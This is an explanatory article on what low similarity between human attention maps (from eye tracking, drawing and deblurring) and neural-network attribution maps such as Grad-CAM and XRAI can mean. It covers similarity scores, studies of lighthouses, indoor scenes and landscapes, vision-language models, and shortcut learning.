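# What low similarity between human and neural-network attention maps can mean

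## How attention maps of people and of image classifiers are made

An image classifier is a program that assigns a photograph to one class from a fixed list, such as "lighthouse" or "office". The accurate ones are deep neural networks, which perform a long series of simple arithmetic steps using millions of numbers set by training on labelled photographs. Nobody can tell from those numbers why a network classified a particular picture as a lighthouse. Researchers therefore compute attention maps, which weight each part of an image by how much the network relied on it. A number of studies compare these with maps made from people doing the same task.

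The two kinds of map can disagree on quite simple pictures. In *Do humans and Convolutional Neural Networks attend to similar areas* (2023), Müller, Dürschmidt and colleagues had 25 people and a network classify photographs from six classes, lighthouses among them. People mostly looked at the upper part of the tower, and when the researchers asked them to outline the relevant area, they favoured the upper part again. The network's map tended to highlight the lower part. (The paper offers this as an impression from inspecting the maps and gives no count.)

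In a follow-up, *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder*, Müller, Thoß and colleagues (2023) list three things such a mismatch could mean. The network may rely on image areas that are unsuitable for the task, such as the rocks and shoreline around the lighthouse. The method that produced the network's map may misidentify the areas the network used, putting the highlight in the wrong place. Or people may be wrong about which areas matter, and the lamp room may be less informative than they suppose. Which of these is plausible depends a good deal on how each map was made.

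A human map is an attention map made from people's eye movements, drawings or other selections. A network map is made with an attribution method, which estimates how much each image area contributed to a network's output. Much of the literature calls network maps "saliency maps" or "attribution maps". Müller, Thoß and colleagues prefer "attention maps" because the other names fit human data badly, but using the same name for human and network maps obscures a difference in what they measure.

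### Human maps

To get a human map, researchers must give people something to do, and this elicitation task shapes the result. Eye tracking is the most common choice. A person sees sharply only within a small central zone, so the eyes move in jumps and stop at one place after another; a stop is called a fixation. Müller, Dürschmidt and colleagues recorded fixations while people pressed one of six keys to name the class. They discarded the first fixation, which had begun before the photograph appeared, and all fixations shorter than 180 milliseconds. Around each remaining one they placed a disc with a radius of 58 pixels, roughly the reach of sharp vision on their screen, whose weight fell from 1 at the centre to 1/58 at the rim. (The paper describes the fall-off both as Gaussian, meaning bell-shaped, and as linear.) They multiplied each disc by the duration of its fixation and added everything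 up:

$$H(u) = \sum_{f} d_f \, G(\lVert u - p_f \rVert)$$

Here $H(u)$ is the weight at image location $u$, $p_f$ the position of fixation $f$, $d_f$ its duration and $G$ the bell-shaped weight. A fixation of 600 milliseconds counts three times as much as one of 200. The sum includes the fixations of all 25 people, so it produces one map for the group, and people who looked longer influence it more. The researchers also tried giving everyone equal influence, which changed little.

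Gaze tracking records where people looked, even if they could not have reported it. It misses what they took in without looking at it directly, and people can often tell the class of a scene at a glance, before their eyes move. It also records glances unrelated to the task. To partly address these problems, the same study ran a second version, gaze-pointing, in which people deliberately looked at the areas most relevant to their decision. The gaze maps in the follow-up experiments come from this version.

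In the simpler drawing method, people named the class and then clicked the corners of a polygon around the area they considered most relevant. Each person's drawing has only two values, one inside the polygon and zero outside, so gradation appears only when the researchers add the drawings together. Because the result records a conscious judgement, it can miss areas that people use without knowing it. In images of a desert or a wheat field, it may also include far more than anyone needs to name the class.

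In a third procedure, people sharpen parts of a blurred image. *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering* (Das, Agrawal and colleagues, 2016) used it for a related task, in which a program or a person answers a question about a picture. Each stroke of the mouse sharpened an area a little more, so even a single person's map has gradations. The study tested three versions of the task. In the first, people did not know the answer in advance and sometimes stopped too early. Asked how many players were in a picture, someone might uncover two, type "2" and never find the third. The second version supplied the answer and asked people to sharpen as little as possible while leaving the question answerable. A separate group then answered the questions from the partly sharpened pictures and got 78.7 percent right, compared with 75.2 percent for pictures from the first version and 80.0 percent for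 the original images. The third version also showed people the sharp original beside the blurred copy. Accuracy fell to 71.2 percent, perhaps because people found it odd to imagine someone else who could not see what they saw. Maps made this way don't show how people used the blurred image itself, which already reveals the rough layout of the scene.

In the last procedure, people choose from patches that have already been cut. For *Dissonance Between Human and Machine Understanding* (2019), Zhang, Singh and colleagues divided photographs into patches of similar pixels, told people which object was in the picture, and had them select and order the patches by relevance. The same patches can then be scored for a network, which makes the two easier to compare. Zhang and colleagues did this with SHAP, an attribution method that treats each patch as a player in a game and applies a rule from game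 theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. The order people give records relative importance, which a single outline does not. But people can't mark part of a patch, and those who have just read the word "kimono" are likely to select all the patches of the kimono before any of the surroundings.

### Network maps

Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Human and Model Attention*, put all attribution methods into one form:

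$$S = \Phi(f, x, c)$$

The method $\Phi$ takes a trained network $f$, an image $x$ and a class $c$, and returns a map $S$ with a signed score for each location. The score is positive where the location counts towards class $c$ and negative where it counts against it. Studies differ in which class they choose. Stefani and colleagues compute the map for the class that the network predicted. Müller, Dürschmidt and colleagues use the correct class, so if the network mistakes a lighthouse for an oil rig, their map shows the evidence for "lighthouse" rather than for "oil rig".

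The most direct way to obtain such scores is to cover one patch of the image at a time and measure how much the class score drops. This requires running the network again for every patch. Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients and XRAI avoid most of this work by using gradients. A gradient is the rate at which the score would change if a pixel or a number inside the network changed slightly, and one backward pass through the network computes all these gradients.

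**Grad-CAM**, short for Gradient-weighted Class Activation Mapping, is the method that comparisons with people have used most. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, designed it for convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image in layer after layer. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that are high where its pattern occurs. Grad-CAM works on the last convolutional layer, where the patterns are complex enough to resemble object parts and the grid still preserves their location. Its first step is to give each feature map $A^k$ a weight for class $c$ by averaging the gradients over the grid:

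$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}$$

The symbol $y^c$ stands for the score of class $c$, $A_{ij}^k$ for the value of feature map $k$ in grid cell $(i,j)$, and $Z$ for the number of cells. The second step adds up the weighted feature maps and replaces every negative result with zero, an operation called ReLU:

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\right)$$

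Suppose there are two feature maps, with weights 0.5 and −0.4. A cell where their values are 2 and 1 gets 1.0 − 0.4 = 0.6 and shows up on the map. A cell with values 2 and 3 gets 1.0 − 1.2 = −0.2, which becomes zero. Selvaraju and colleagues drop the negative values because those cells probably belong to other classes in the picture, and because keeping them made the maps worse at locating objects. A dark cell on a Grad-CAM map may therefore be neutral or may have counted against the class.

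The final step enlarges the grid to the size of the image by smooth (bilinear) interpolation. The lighthouse study used a ResNet-152, which had 2,048 feature maps of 14 by 14 cells at this point, and photographs of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. Each cell therefore covers a square about 73 pixels wide, which can be larger than the lamp room of a distant lighthouse.

**Integrated Gradients** works on single pixels. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, start from a weakness of the plain gradient, which can be zero for an input that matters a great deal. Their example is a tiny network with one input, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$. Its output climbs from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat after that. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, though the input is plainly the reason that the output is 1. The remedy is to collect gradients along the whole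 way from a blank starting image, the baseline $x'$, to the actual image $x$:

$$IG_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_{0}^{1} \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

For the tiny network, with baseline 0 and input 2, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path from baseline to input and 0 over the second. The integral is ½, and multiplying it by 2 gives the input a score of 1, which is the whole change in the network's output. In general, the scores of all pixels add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, the difference between the network's output for the image and for the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness. In practice, a computer approximates the integral with a sum of 20 to 300 steps.

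Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black image as the baseline for object recognition, but *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019) still describes the selection of a baseline as an open research question. One reason is that with a black baseline, black pixels get no credit however important they were, because they equal the baseline and the factor in front of the integral is zero. In *XRAI*, Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2019) show a black beetle for which the method credits the bright background and leaves out the middle of the insect.

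**XRAI**, the method of that paper, runs Integrated Gradients from a black and from a white baseline, so that every brightness has the same chance of receiving credit. It then moves from pixels to regions. A standard algorithm divides the photograph into regions along its visible edges, six times over with different settings, which yields a pool of overlapping regions from small to large. XRAI begins with an empty mask $M$ and computes for each region $s$ the average credit of the pixels that the region would add:

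$$g_s = \sum_{i \in s \setminus M} \frac{A_i}{\mathrm{area}(s \setminus M)}$$

$A_i$ is the credit that Integrated Gradients assigns to pixel $i$. The region with the highest $g_s$ joins the mask, and the procedure repeats until the mask covers the image or no regions remain. Regions that join earlier rank as more important. In a photograph of two goldfinches, the top-ranked 3 percent of the area covers one bird and the top 10 percent covers both. The method sums credit over regions because the values of single pixels are erratic and their sums are steadier. In a picture of a cat and a dog, with "cat" as the class, both animals contain pixels with positive and negative credit, but the total is positive for the cat and negative for the dog.

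XRAI and Grad-CAM can produce rather different maps from the same network and photograph, because XRAI's regions follow visible edges while Grad-CAM's blobs follow a coarse grid.

### What a dark area means

A standard convolutional network has no selective attention. It applies the same filters to every part of the image, including the lamp room and the base of the lighthouse. If the lamp room is dark on the network's map, the network still processed it, but the method estimates that the lamp room did not raise the score for "lighthouse".

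If the base is dark on a gaze map, nobody's eyes stopped there, but people may still have seen it in their peripheral vision and even relied on it. They may also have stared at a spot because they expected to find something there and did not. Müller, Dürschmidt and colleagues note that eye movements reflect a search as it unfolds, whereas a network map concerns the final decision. On a drawing, a dark area is one that people judged unimportant or perhaps just didn't bother to include.

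### Attention weights in transformers

Confusingly, some networks contain a component that is itself called attention, and some studies compare people with that component instead of with an attribution map. The main example is the vision transformer, which cuts the image into square patches and represents each as a list of numbers. In every layer, each patch $i$ has a query vector $q_i$ and each patch $j$ a key vector $k_j$. The attention weight, as *Eyes on Target* (2025) explains in its background section, comes from the product of the two, scaled by the vector length $d_k$ and passed through a softmax, which makes the weights of each patch sum to 1:

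$$A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)$$

The weight sets how much information from patch $j$ is added to patch $i$ at that step. The formula doesn't include a class, so the weights are the same for "lighthouse" and "oil rig", and a large weight can carry evidence for or against a class. A transformer also has many layers, each with several sets of weights, called heads. Attention rollout, a common way to merge the layers, also doesn't separate evidence for a class from evidence against it. ViT-LRP, which Stefani and colleagues use, combines the gradient of the class score with a relevance value passed back from the output, and keeps only the positive part. Because its result depends on the class, it is an attribution method in the sense used above.

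Studies that use raw attention weights can still be informative, but they answer a different question. *A Saccade-inspired Approach to Image Classification using Vision Transformer Attention Maps* (2026) takes its maps from DINO, a transformer trained without class labels or gaze data, whose heads can highlight several separate areas at once. Das and colleagues compared people with question-answering models that predate vision transformers, but the same caution applies. Attention in those models is an intermediate quantity that training adjusts to get answers right, and the researchers call it fortuitous that some of it makes sense to a human viewer.

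### From map to segment

A heat map can't itself be classified, so experiments that test how useful a map is first turn it into a picture. Müller, Thoß and colleagues rank all pixels of a photograph by their weight, keep the top 5 percent and cover the rest in black. The remaining pixels form a segment, which may consist of several separate parts. In a photograph of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, the segment contains about 52,400 pixels, roughly the area of ten grid cells on a Grad-CAM map. Summed drawings have large areas with exactly the same weight, so no cutoff would keep exactly 5 percent. The researchers therefore smooth the drawings lightly to break the ties, and they smooth XRAI maps in a similar way to make the segments comparable.

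There are two reasons for the figure of 5 percent. First, an earlier eye-tracking study by Rong and colleagues found that areas of this size separate human from network maps best, and that the maps become hard to tell apart at around 20 percent. Second, the fixations of all 25 people together covered only 11 percent of the lighthouse and windmill photographs on average, and 5.3 percent in one case, so a larger area would have included parts of the image that nobody had looked at.

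A fixed cut conveniently makes segments equal in size, but it discards differences in weight between pixels. A pixel just above the threshold counts as much as the peak of the map, and one just below it is dropped. This probably matters little for an image of a lighthouse, where the weight is concentrated. In an image of a desert, the weight may be spread almost evenly over the sand, so that small differences determine which part of the sand ends up in the segment.

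## How similar the two kinds of map have been found to be

Das and colleagues made an early comparison between the areas that people sharpened with the mouse and the attention weights of question-answering programs. People's maps resembled one another more than they resembled the programs' maps, although agreement between people was also far from complete.

Four later eye-tracking studies also found low similarity, according to Müller and colleagues' literature review. They are hard to compare because people drove cars in one, described chest X-rays aloud in another, and saw each picture for only 150 milliseconds in a third. The studies also used different similarity scores.

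### The scores

The Dice score compares two masks, $A$ and $B$, which mark the most heavily weighted pixels of each map:

$$\mathrm{Dice}(A,B) = \frac{2\,|A \cap B|}{|A| + |B|}$$

The vertical bars stand for the number of pixels. If both masks cover 5 percent of the photograph, the Dice score is the share of one mask that lies inside the other, so a score of .43 means that 43 percent of the pixels in the human mask are also in the network mask.

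The Pearson correlation needs no cutoff and uses the weights of all pixels:

$$r = \frac{\sum_u (H(u)-\bar H)(N(u)-\bar N)}{\sqrt{\sum_u (H(u)-\bar H)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_u (N(u)-\bar N)^2}}$$

$H(u)$ and $N(u)$ are the weights of the human and the network map at location $u$, and $\bar H$ and $\bar N$ are their averages over the image. The result is 1 if the weights in one map increase in exact linear relation to those in the other, 0 if the two maps have no linear relation, and −1 if the weights in one decrease in exact linear relation as those in the other increase. Multiplying all the weights of one map by ten does not change the result.

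Three other scores are common in recent work. Normalised scanpath saliency rescales the network map to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then averages its values where people looked, so 0 is chance level. The Kullback-Leibler divergence treats both maps as probability distributions and measures how poorly the network map approximates the human one. It is 0 for identical maps, has no upper limit, and rises steeply when the network map is close to 0 where people looked. The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each map with the average of the two, which makes it symmetric and keeps it between 0 and 1.

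None of these scores reveals which of the two maps is at fault when they disagree.

### Lighthouses, dining rooms and deserts

Müller and colleagues examined how much the result depends on what people do and what the photograph shows. They chose 60 photographs from Places365, a large collection of labelled scenes, in three groups of 20. The object images showed lighthouses and windmills, where a single object determines the class. The indoor scenes were offices and dining rooms, which both contain tables and chairs, so the class depends on the combination of objects. The landscapes were deserts and wheat fields, which have no defining object.

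Twenty-eight people took part, but the eye tracker failed to store the recordings of three. The other 25 classified all 60 photographs three times, first with spontaneous gaze, then with gaze-pointing, and then with drawing. The order was the same for everyone, so people had already seen each photograph twice before they drew on it. The network, a ResNet-152, had to choose among all 365 classes of the collection it had learned, while people chose among six keys. The correct class was among the network's five best guesses for 85 percent of the photographs. The network received the photographs at 224 by 224 pixels, and people saw them at 1,024 by 1,024.

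The researchers compared the three human maps with the network's Grad-CAM map and with each other. These are the average scores that Müller and colleagues published in 2024:

| Maps compared | Dice, objects | Dice, indoor | Dice, landscapes | Pearson, objects | Pearson, indoor | Pearson, landscapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous gaze and Grad-CAM | .40 | .20 | .13 | .31 | .24 | .30 |
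| Gaze-pointing and Grad-CAM | .37 | .28 | .13 | .33 | .26 | .28 |
| Drawing and Grad-CAM | .53 | .31 | .06 | .55 | .52 | .55 |
| Spontaneous gaze and gaze-pointing | .66 | .54 | .44 | .64 | .80 | .74 |
| Spontaneous gaze and drawing | .57 | .36 | .17 | .28 | .50 | .40 |
| Gaze-pointing and drawing | .60 | .42 | .30 | .38 | .53 | .46 |

Averaged over the three human tasks, the Dice score with Grad-CAM was .43 for objects, .26 for indoor scenes and .11 for landscapes. The type of image accounted for about 45 percent of the variance not explained by other factors, a large effect.

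The human task also affected the overlap, and its effect depended on the type of image. For objects, drawings overlapped with Grad-CAM clearly more than either kind of gaze did. For indoor scenes, spontaneous gaze overlapped least. For landscapes, drawings had the lowest score of all, but the differences between tasks were not statistically significant. Scores also varied a great deal between individual photographs. Drawings of indoor scenes, for example, had an average score of .31 with a standard deviation of .27.

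The researchers had expected the eye-movement maps, at least those from gaze-pointing, to resemble the network's maps more than the drawn maps did. They expected this because context guides eye movements, and earlier work had found that networks use context that people leave out when they select areas by hand. They later called the prediction "somewhat naïve", because people can use context to guide their eyes without looking at it.

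Their inspection of the maps suggests another reason why drawings did better. People looked at boats next to lighthouses and always at the person in an office when there was one. Grad-CAM highlighted a human face only once and ignored boats beside lighthouses by the sea. Drawings of lighthouses left the boats out as well. The network map had oddities of its own, such as marking a car in front of an urban lighthouse and missing a lighthouse in the snow entirely. (As with the tower bases, the paper gives no counts for most of these.)

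These findings don't show that drawing is the better way to record what people use. Müller and colleagues point out that choosing the elicitation task that gives the highest similarity would be circular, because similarity is what the study is supposed to test.

### Chance and ceiling

Whether .43 or .11 is low depends on what score one would expect by chance and what score one could reasonably hope for. To calculate the chance score, suppose the human and network masks each cover 5 percent of the photograph and their positions are unrelated. Any pixel of the human mask then has a 5 percent chance of lying in the network mask, so the masks share 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025 of the image on average. Dividing this by 0.05, the size of each mask, gives an expected Dice score of .05.

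The score of .06 for drawings of landscapes is therefore about what two unrelated masks would produce. With 20 photographs and a standard deviation of .11, the average has a standard error of about .025, which is larger than the .01 difference between the score and the chance level of .05. Spontaneous gaze on landscapes averages .13, more than three standard errors above chance, so the overlap is small but probably real.

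The value of .05 is based on the assumption that neither mask favours one part of the picture. People tend to look at the centre, and a network map that also favoured the centre would overlap with their gaze more often than that, whatever the photograph showed. Müller and colleagues saw no centre bias in their Grad-CAM maps, so .05 seems fair for this study, though it would be too low for many others.

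A score of 1 is not a realistic upper end, because people's own maps changed with the task, and a network map can hardly be expected to match a drawing better than the gaze of the people who drew it. Averaged over the three pairs of tasks, the Dice score between the human maps was .61 for objects, .44 for indoor scenes and .30 for landscapes. These figures are a practical ceiling, although a network could mathematically score higher. They compare pooled maps from the same 25 people, not one person with another. Pooling should raise agreement by evening out individual differences, while the change of task should lower it.

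On a scale where chance is 0 percent and the human-human score is 100 percent, the averages above put Grad-CAM at about 68 percent for objects, 54 percent for indoor scenes and 24 percent for landscapes. Grad-CAM therefore still does worst on landscapes relative to human agreement, but part of the drop from .43 to .11 occurs because people's maps of a desert also disagree with each other.

The object images gave a different result. Drawings of lighthouses and windmills had a Dice score of .53 with Grad-CAM, almost as high as their score of .57 with the same people's spontaneous gaze, so "low similarity" is a poor description here.

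### The same maps, compared by correlation

The large effect of image type disappears when similarity is measured by Pearson correlation. Drawings correlate with Grad-CAM at .55 for objects, .52 for indoor scenes and .55 for landscapes, while both kinds of gaze correlate with it at roughly .3 for all three. Müller and colleagues found no statistically significant effect of image type and no significant interaction between image type and task.

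The most striking case is drawings of landscapes, which overlap with Grad-CAM maps barely more than chance by the Dice score, even though the same maps correlate at .55. The size of the drawings probably explains the difference. People's combined polygons covered an average of 60.5 percent of a landscape, compared with 14.3 percent of an object image. The Dice score uses only the top 5 percent of the image, a small and perhaps arbitrary part of such a map. The correlation also rewards agreement about the rest of the image, for instance that the sky matters less than the sand.

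An artificial example shows how much the Dice score and the correlation can differ. Suppose a desert photograph is divided into 100 cells, 40 of sky and 60 of sand. Both the human and the network map give sky cells a weight of 0 and sand cells a weight of 1, except that the human map gives five sand cells on the left a weight of 1.1, and the network map gives five sand cells on the right a weight of 1.1. The top 5 percent of cells in the two maps do not overlap, so the Dice score is 0, but the correlation between the full maps is .998.

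Both scores are valid. The Dice score better shows whether people and the network rely most on the same spot, while the correlation better shows whether they broadly agree on which parts of the picture matter.

When similarity is measured by correlation, a network's maps can also be more similar to one kind of human map than other human maps are. Averaged over all photographs, people's drawings correlate with Grad-CAM at .54, but with gaze-pointing only at .45 and with spontaneous gaze at .39. I don't think this is strong evidence of shared reasoning, since drawings and Grad-CAM maps both consist of broad patches, while gaze maps have many narrow peaks. The common statement that people's maps resemble each other more than they resemble a network's holds on average for the Dice score (.45 against .27), but for the correlation it depends on which human maps are compared.

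### Other network designs

Some earlier comparisons found fairly good agreement between networks and people. Langlois and colleagues (2021) reported that gradient-based maps predict which parts of an image people select. *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models* (Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues, 2026) adds that these maps predicted the selections better than the attention mechanisms built into networks. It also cites two studies of training. Fel and colleagues (2022) found that network maps had become less like human ones as networks became more accurate. Yamamoto and colleagues (2025) found that a vision transformer's raw attention resembled human gaze after training without labels, but not after the same architecture had learned to classify labelled images.

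Stefani and colleagues compared three designs on three kinds of picture. Besides a convolutional network (ResNet-50) and a vision transformer, they tested Vision Mamba, a newer design that works through the image patches as a sequence, in both directions. The gaze data came from 25 people telling bird species apart, one radiologist reading chest X-rays, and 20 people freely viewing faces. Each cell below gives the Pearson correlation with human gaze first and then the Jensen-Shannon similarity, which is 1 minus the divergence:

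| Network and attribution method | Birds | Chest X-rays | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Grad-CAM | .74 / .61 | .15 / .55 | .68 / .62 |
| Vision transformer, ViT-LRP | .60 / .54 | .16 / .48 | .46 / .54 |
| Vision Mamba, MambaLRP | .13 / .34 | −.01 / .82 | −.11 / .36 |

On bird photographs, ResNet-50's maps correlate with human gaze at .74, which is high for this literature and equal to their correlation with the vision transformer's maps. These photographs usually have one bird near the middle, which probably raises the agreement.

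On X-rays, Vision Mamba has the highest Jensen-Shannon similarity in the comparison but a correlation of almost zero. Stefani and colleagues conclude that its map shows correctly where to look but not how strongly. This is doubtful, because if both maps were concentrated on the lungs and nearly empty elsewhere, the contrast between lungs and background would itself produce a positive correlation. Since the overlap is high and the correlation is almost zero, the area the maps share must be almost the entire image.

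Two spread-out maps can have a high Jensen-Shannon similarity even when they are uncorrelated. For example, if the human map gives four patches weights of .375, .375, .125 and .125, and the network map gives them .375, .125, .375 and .125, the correlation is exactly 0 but the Jensen-Shannon similarity is about .91. This happens even though each map gives some patches three times the weight of others. Stefani and colleagues describe Mamba's X-ray maps as highly localised, which is hard to reconcile with its similarity scores. Vision Mamba was the least accurate of the three networks on X-rays, with 64 percent correct compared with 81 percent for the transformer.

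A similar problem affects their result on freezing, which means training little more than the last layer of a pre-trained network. The frozen transformer had a Jensen-Shannon similarity of .65 on X-rays, compared with .48 for the fully trained one, and the researchers count this as better alignment with people. But the correlation fell from .16 to −.04, and accuracy fell to 74 percent.

The measured similarity also depends on the attribution method. For ResNet-50 on X-rays, replacing Grad-CAM with Score-CAM, a related method that doesn't use gradients, raised the correlation from .15 to .35, even though the network and the radiologist's gaze were the same.

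### Vision-language models

Two studies from 2026 compare human gaze with vision-language models, which take in pictures and produce text. Christian and colleagues trained four small captioning models on the same data. Each model paired an encoder that processes the picture (a convolutional network or a vision transformer) with a decoder that writes the caption (a transformer or an LSTM, an older design that produces text word by word from a running memory). Forty-nine people viewed 200 photographs while either describing the scene or saying what a person in it was paying attention to. The network maps were the decoders' raw attention weights rather than attribution maps.

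The study used the Spearman correlation, which is a Pearson correlation computed on ranks instead of weights. The ceiling, based on comparing individual people with each other, was only .27 when they reported someone's attention and .25 when they described the scene. The convolutional encoder with an LSTM decoder reached 89 percent of the ceiling in both tasks, while the two transformers together reached 57 and 47 percent, respectively. A raw correlation of .22 is therefore close to the level of agreement between people, although it would look poor without the ceiling for comparison.

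Much of that apparent agreement comes from people's tendency to look near the centre of any picture. Christian and colleagues predicted where people would look in each photograph by averaging their fixations on the other 199. This average map contains no information about the photograph being predicted, yet it reached 94 percent of the ceiling when people described the scene, more than any of the four models. After the researchers statistically removed the average map's influence, the best model's score dropped from 89 to 54 percent in that task and from 89 to 68 percent in the other. All four models still predicted gaze better than chance, so their maps carry some information about the individual image.

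The models with LSTM decoders also spread their attention almost evenly over the picture, with an effective spread of about 195 of 196 patches, compared with 18 to 26 for people. Comparing ranks does not capture this, because a patch ranks above its neighbour however small the difference in weight. The transformer decoders were more concentrated, though still much less than people, and matched the location of human gaze less well than the LSTM decoders did. The LSTM decoders also did better on five other scores, so the ordering does not depend on the choice of ranks. Blurring the maps raised agreement for every model, by 3.5 to 14.4 percentage points of the ceiling.

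Larger models did not do consistently better. Molmo, with 7 billion parameters, reached 86 and 94 percent of the ceiling, about the same as the best small model, which has 63 million. Qwen3.5, with 9 billion, reached 76 and 66 percent. Molmo's scores fell less once the centre was accounted for, to 78 and 89 percent.

In *Comparing Human Gaze and Vision-Language Model Attention in Safety-Relevant Environments*, Wang and Vallejo (2026) had ten people look at 33 pictures of streets, corridors and other everyday places for ten seconds each. They then asked GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and three other commercial models to list 20 to 25 points where people would look, and blurred these points into a map. The correlation between GPT-4o's maps and human gaze averaged .52 and ranged from .19 to .78 across pictures. Gemini Pro had the highest correlation (.57) and the highest normalised scanpath saliency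 (1.13), but the worst Kullback-Leibler divergence of the four models (2.75, compared with 1.77 for GPT-4o).

These correlations are higher than those for gaze in the lighthouse study, but they measure something different. The models were asked to predict where people would look, with instructions to give priority to faces, people, vehicles and hazards, and a suggestion of a mild bias towards the centre. A model can do this well from general knowledge about what people look at, whichever parts of the picture it would use to recognise the scene.

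## The first reading: the network relies on unsuitable image areas

The simplest explanation for a low similarity score is that the network, unlike people, relies on the wrong part of the picture. It may rely on something that does not define the class, such as the rocks and sea around a lighthouse. Or it may rely on a part of the object that is less informative than the part people use. For example, if two species of bird differ only at the throat, a network that relies on the belly will confuse them.

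The two versions predict different mistakes. A network that relies on surroundings should do well on photographs like those it learned from and badly once the surroundings change. A network that relies on a less informative part of the object should confuse similar classes wherever the photographs come from. Researchers can test these predictions without using the network's attention map, whose accuracy is in question.

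### Shortcuts and changed surroundings

Training rewards a network only for naming the training photographs correctly. If most photographs of huskies contain snow, then snow helps to identify huskies, and training does not discourage the network from relying on it. Relying on snow would be a shortcut, which Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* as a decision rule that performs well on standard benchmarks but fails to transfer to harder conditions, such as those outside the laboratory. They trace many of deep learning's problems to shortcuts, and they suspect that animals and people learn shortcuts too, because psychologists, educators and linguists have described related problems.

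By this definition, whether an area is unsuitable depends on what the network is for. Snow is good evidence as long as the test photographs come from the same source as the training photographs. A high similarity score doesn't rule out a shortcut, because a shortcut can also lie inside the object. A network that recognises cats by the texture of their fur relies on the same area as people, but may still fail on a line drawing of a cat.

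In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) tested how well networks recognize animals in new surroundings. They used pictures from twenty camera traps, which are fixed cameras that photograph passing animals automatically. Each camera's background hardly varies, so a network can easily learn it along with the animals. Beery and colleagues trained networks on pictures from a handful of locations, then tested them both there and at new locations. The networks performed excellently at the old locations but poorly at the new ones, and the drop was larger for networks that classified the animals than for those that only had to detect them.

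Reliance on the background would explain this drop, but so could other causes. *WildIng* (2026), which still uses these photographs to test recognition in unfamiliar regions, lists difficulties such as poor light at night, motion blur, plants that hide part of the animal, and animals very close to the lens. If these difficulties vary between locations, accuracy could fall at a new location even for a network that ignores the background.

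Müller and colleagues mention two more specific failures in their literature review. Networks may miss cows on a beach and may report sheep in pictures of green hills that contain no sheep. The second failure is especially hard to explain without the surroundings, because the picture contains no animal for the network to use. People also rely on context, but they usually have no trouble naming an object in an unusual place.

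These cases show that networks sometimes rely on areas that don't define the class, but not that this happened in any particular comparison of attention maps. For example, the network in the lighthouse study classified photographs from the collection it had learned from, so its accuracy on them is weak evidence of how much it depended on the sea.

### Accuracy from a few scattered pixels

Another line of evidence comes from hiding most of the picture. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, looked for the smallest part of a picture that a network needs in order to keep its decision. Formally, they looked for a minimal set of pixels $S$ for which

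$$f_c(x_S) \geq \tau$$

Here $x_S$ is the picture with everything outside $S$ masked, $f_c$ is the probability that the network gives to class $c$, and $\tau$ is a threshold such as 99 percent. The search starts with the whole picture and repeatedly masks the pixel whose loss reduces the network's confidence least, until it has ranked every pixel. The researchers keep the pixels that were masked last. The network classifies these remaining pixels, so the researchers don't have to rely on an estimate of what would be enough, as they would with an attribution method.

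Most of the experiments used CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs (32 by 32 pixels) in ten classes. Five percent of such a photograph is about 51 pixels. Carter and colleagues gave these pixels to the already trained network without changing it, which is called a frozen-network test here. They also ran a retraining test, in which a new network learns from masked pictures only. As a control, they repeated both tests with 5 percent of the pixels selected at random. The results are percentages of correct answers on test pictures:

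| Network | Full pictures | Selected 5%, frozen | Random 5%, frozen | Selected 5%, retrained | Random 5%, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5 | 92.5 | 10.0 | 92.5 | 50.3 |
| ResNet18 | 95.2 | 94.8 | 10.1 | 95.0 | 51.3 |
| VGG16 | 93.7 | 93.3 | 10.0 | 92.6 | 53.7 |

The networks lost almost no accuracy when 95 percent of the picture was missing, and on average were slightly more confident than with the whole picture. Four people classified 100 of these masked pictures and got 19.2 percent right, compared with 10 percent for guessing and about 94 percent for people who see complete pictures. Carter and colleagues call it "overinterpretation" when a network finds strong evidence for a class where people find nothing meaningful.

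The comparison is a little unfair to people because the search selected pixels that suited the network rather than a human viewer. But the comparison does show that a network can classify correctly from pixels that people can't interpret, which is enough for the argument here.

On the larger photographs of ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes, the network Inception v3 needed on average only 9 percent of the pixels to be 90 percent confident. These pixels lay mostly near the borders. For a pizza they covered the edge of the plate and the table, for a giant panda they included bamboo, and for a traffic light they were in the sky. New networks trained on 10 percent of the pixels reached 71.4 percent accuracy, about six points less than the original network on complete photographs. Carter and colleagues call this loss minimal, but it seems larger than that.

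However, a set of pixels can be sufficient without being what the network normally relies on. If the pizza and the table are each enough for a confident answer, the search returns whichever survives the masking, although the network may use both when given the whole photograph. Carter and colleagues found this kind of redundancy when they applied a second search procedure to CIFAR-10. It selected different pixels, more of them near the edges, which were also sufficient.

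Even two networks of the same design can rely on different pixels. Given only the 5 percent of pixels selected for it, one ResNet18 classified 94.8 percent of the pictures correctly. A second ResNet18, trained on the same data from different random starting values, got only 25.8 percent right with those pixels. If equally accurate networks rely on such different pixels, human maps can't closely match all of them, and one trained network's similarity score may be a poor guide to another's.

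Relying on very few pixels seems to harm performance. The sufficient sets were smaller for pictures that a network got wrong than for those it got right. The researchers also randomly deleted a fifth of the pixels during both training and testing, which makes it risky to depend on any small group of them. This lowered ResNet18's accuracy by one percentage point on normal pictures but raised it from 75.1 to 80.4 percent on pictures with noise, blur and similar damage.

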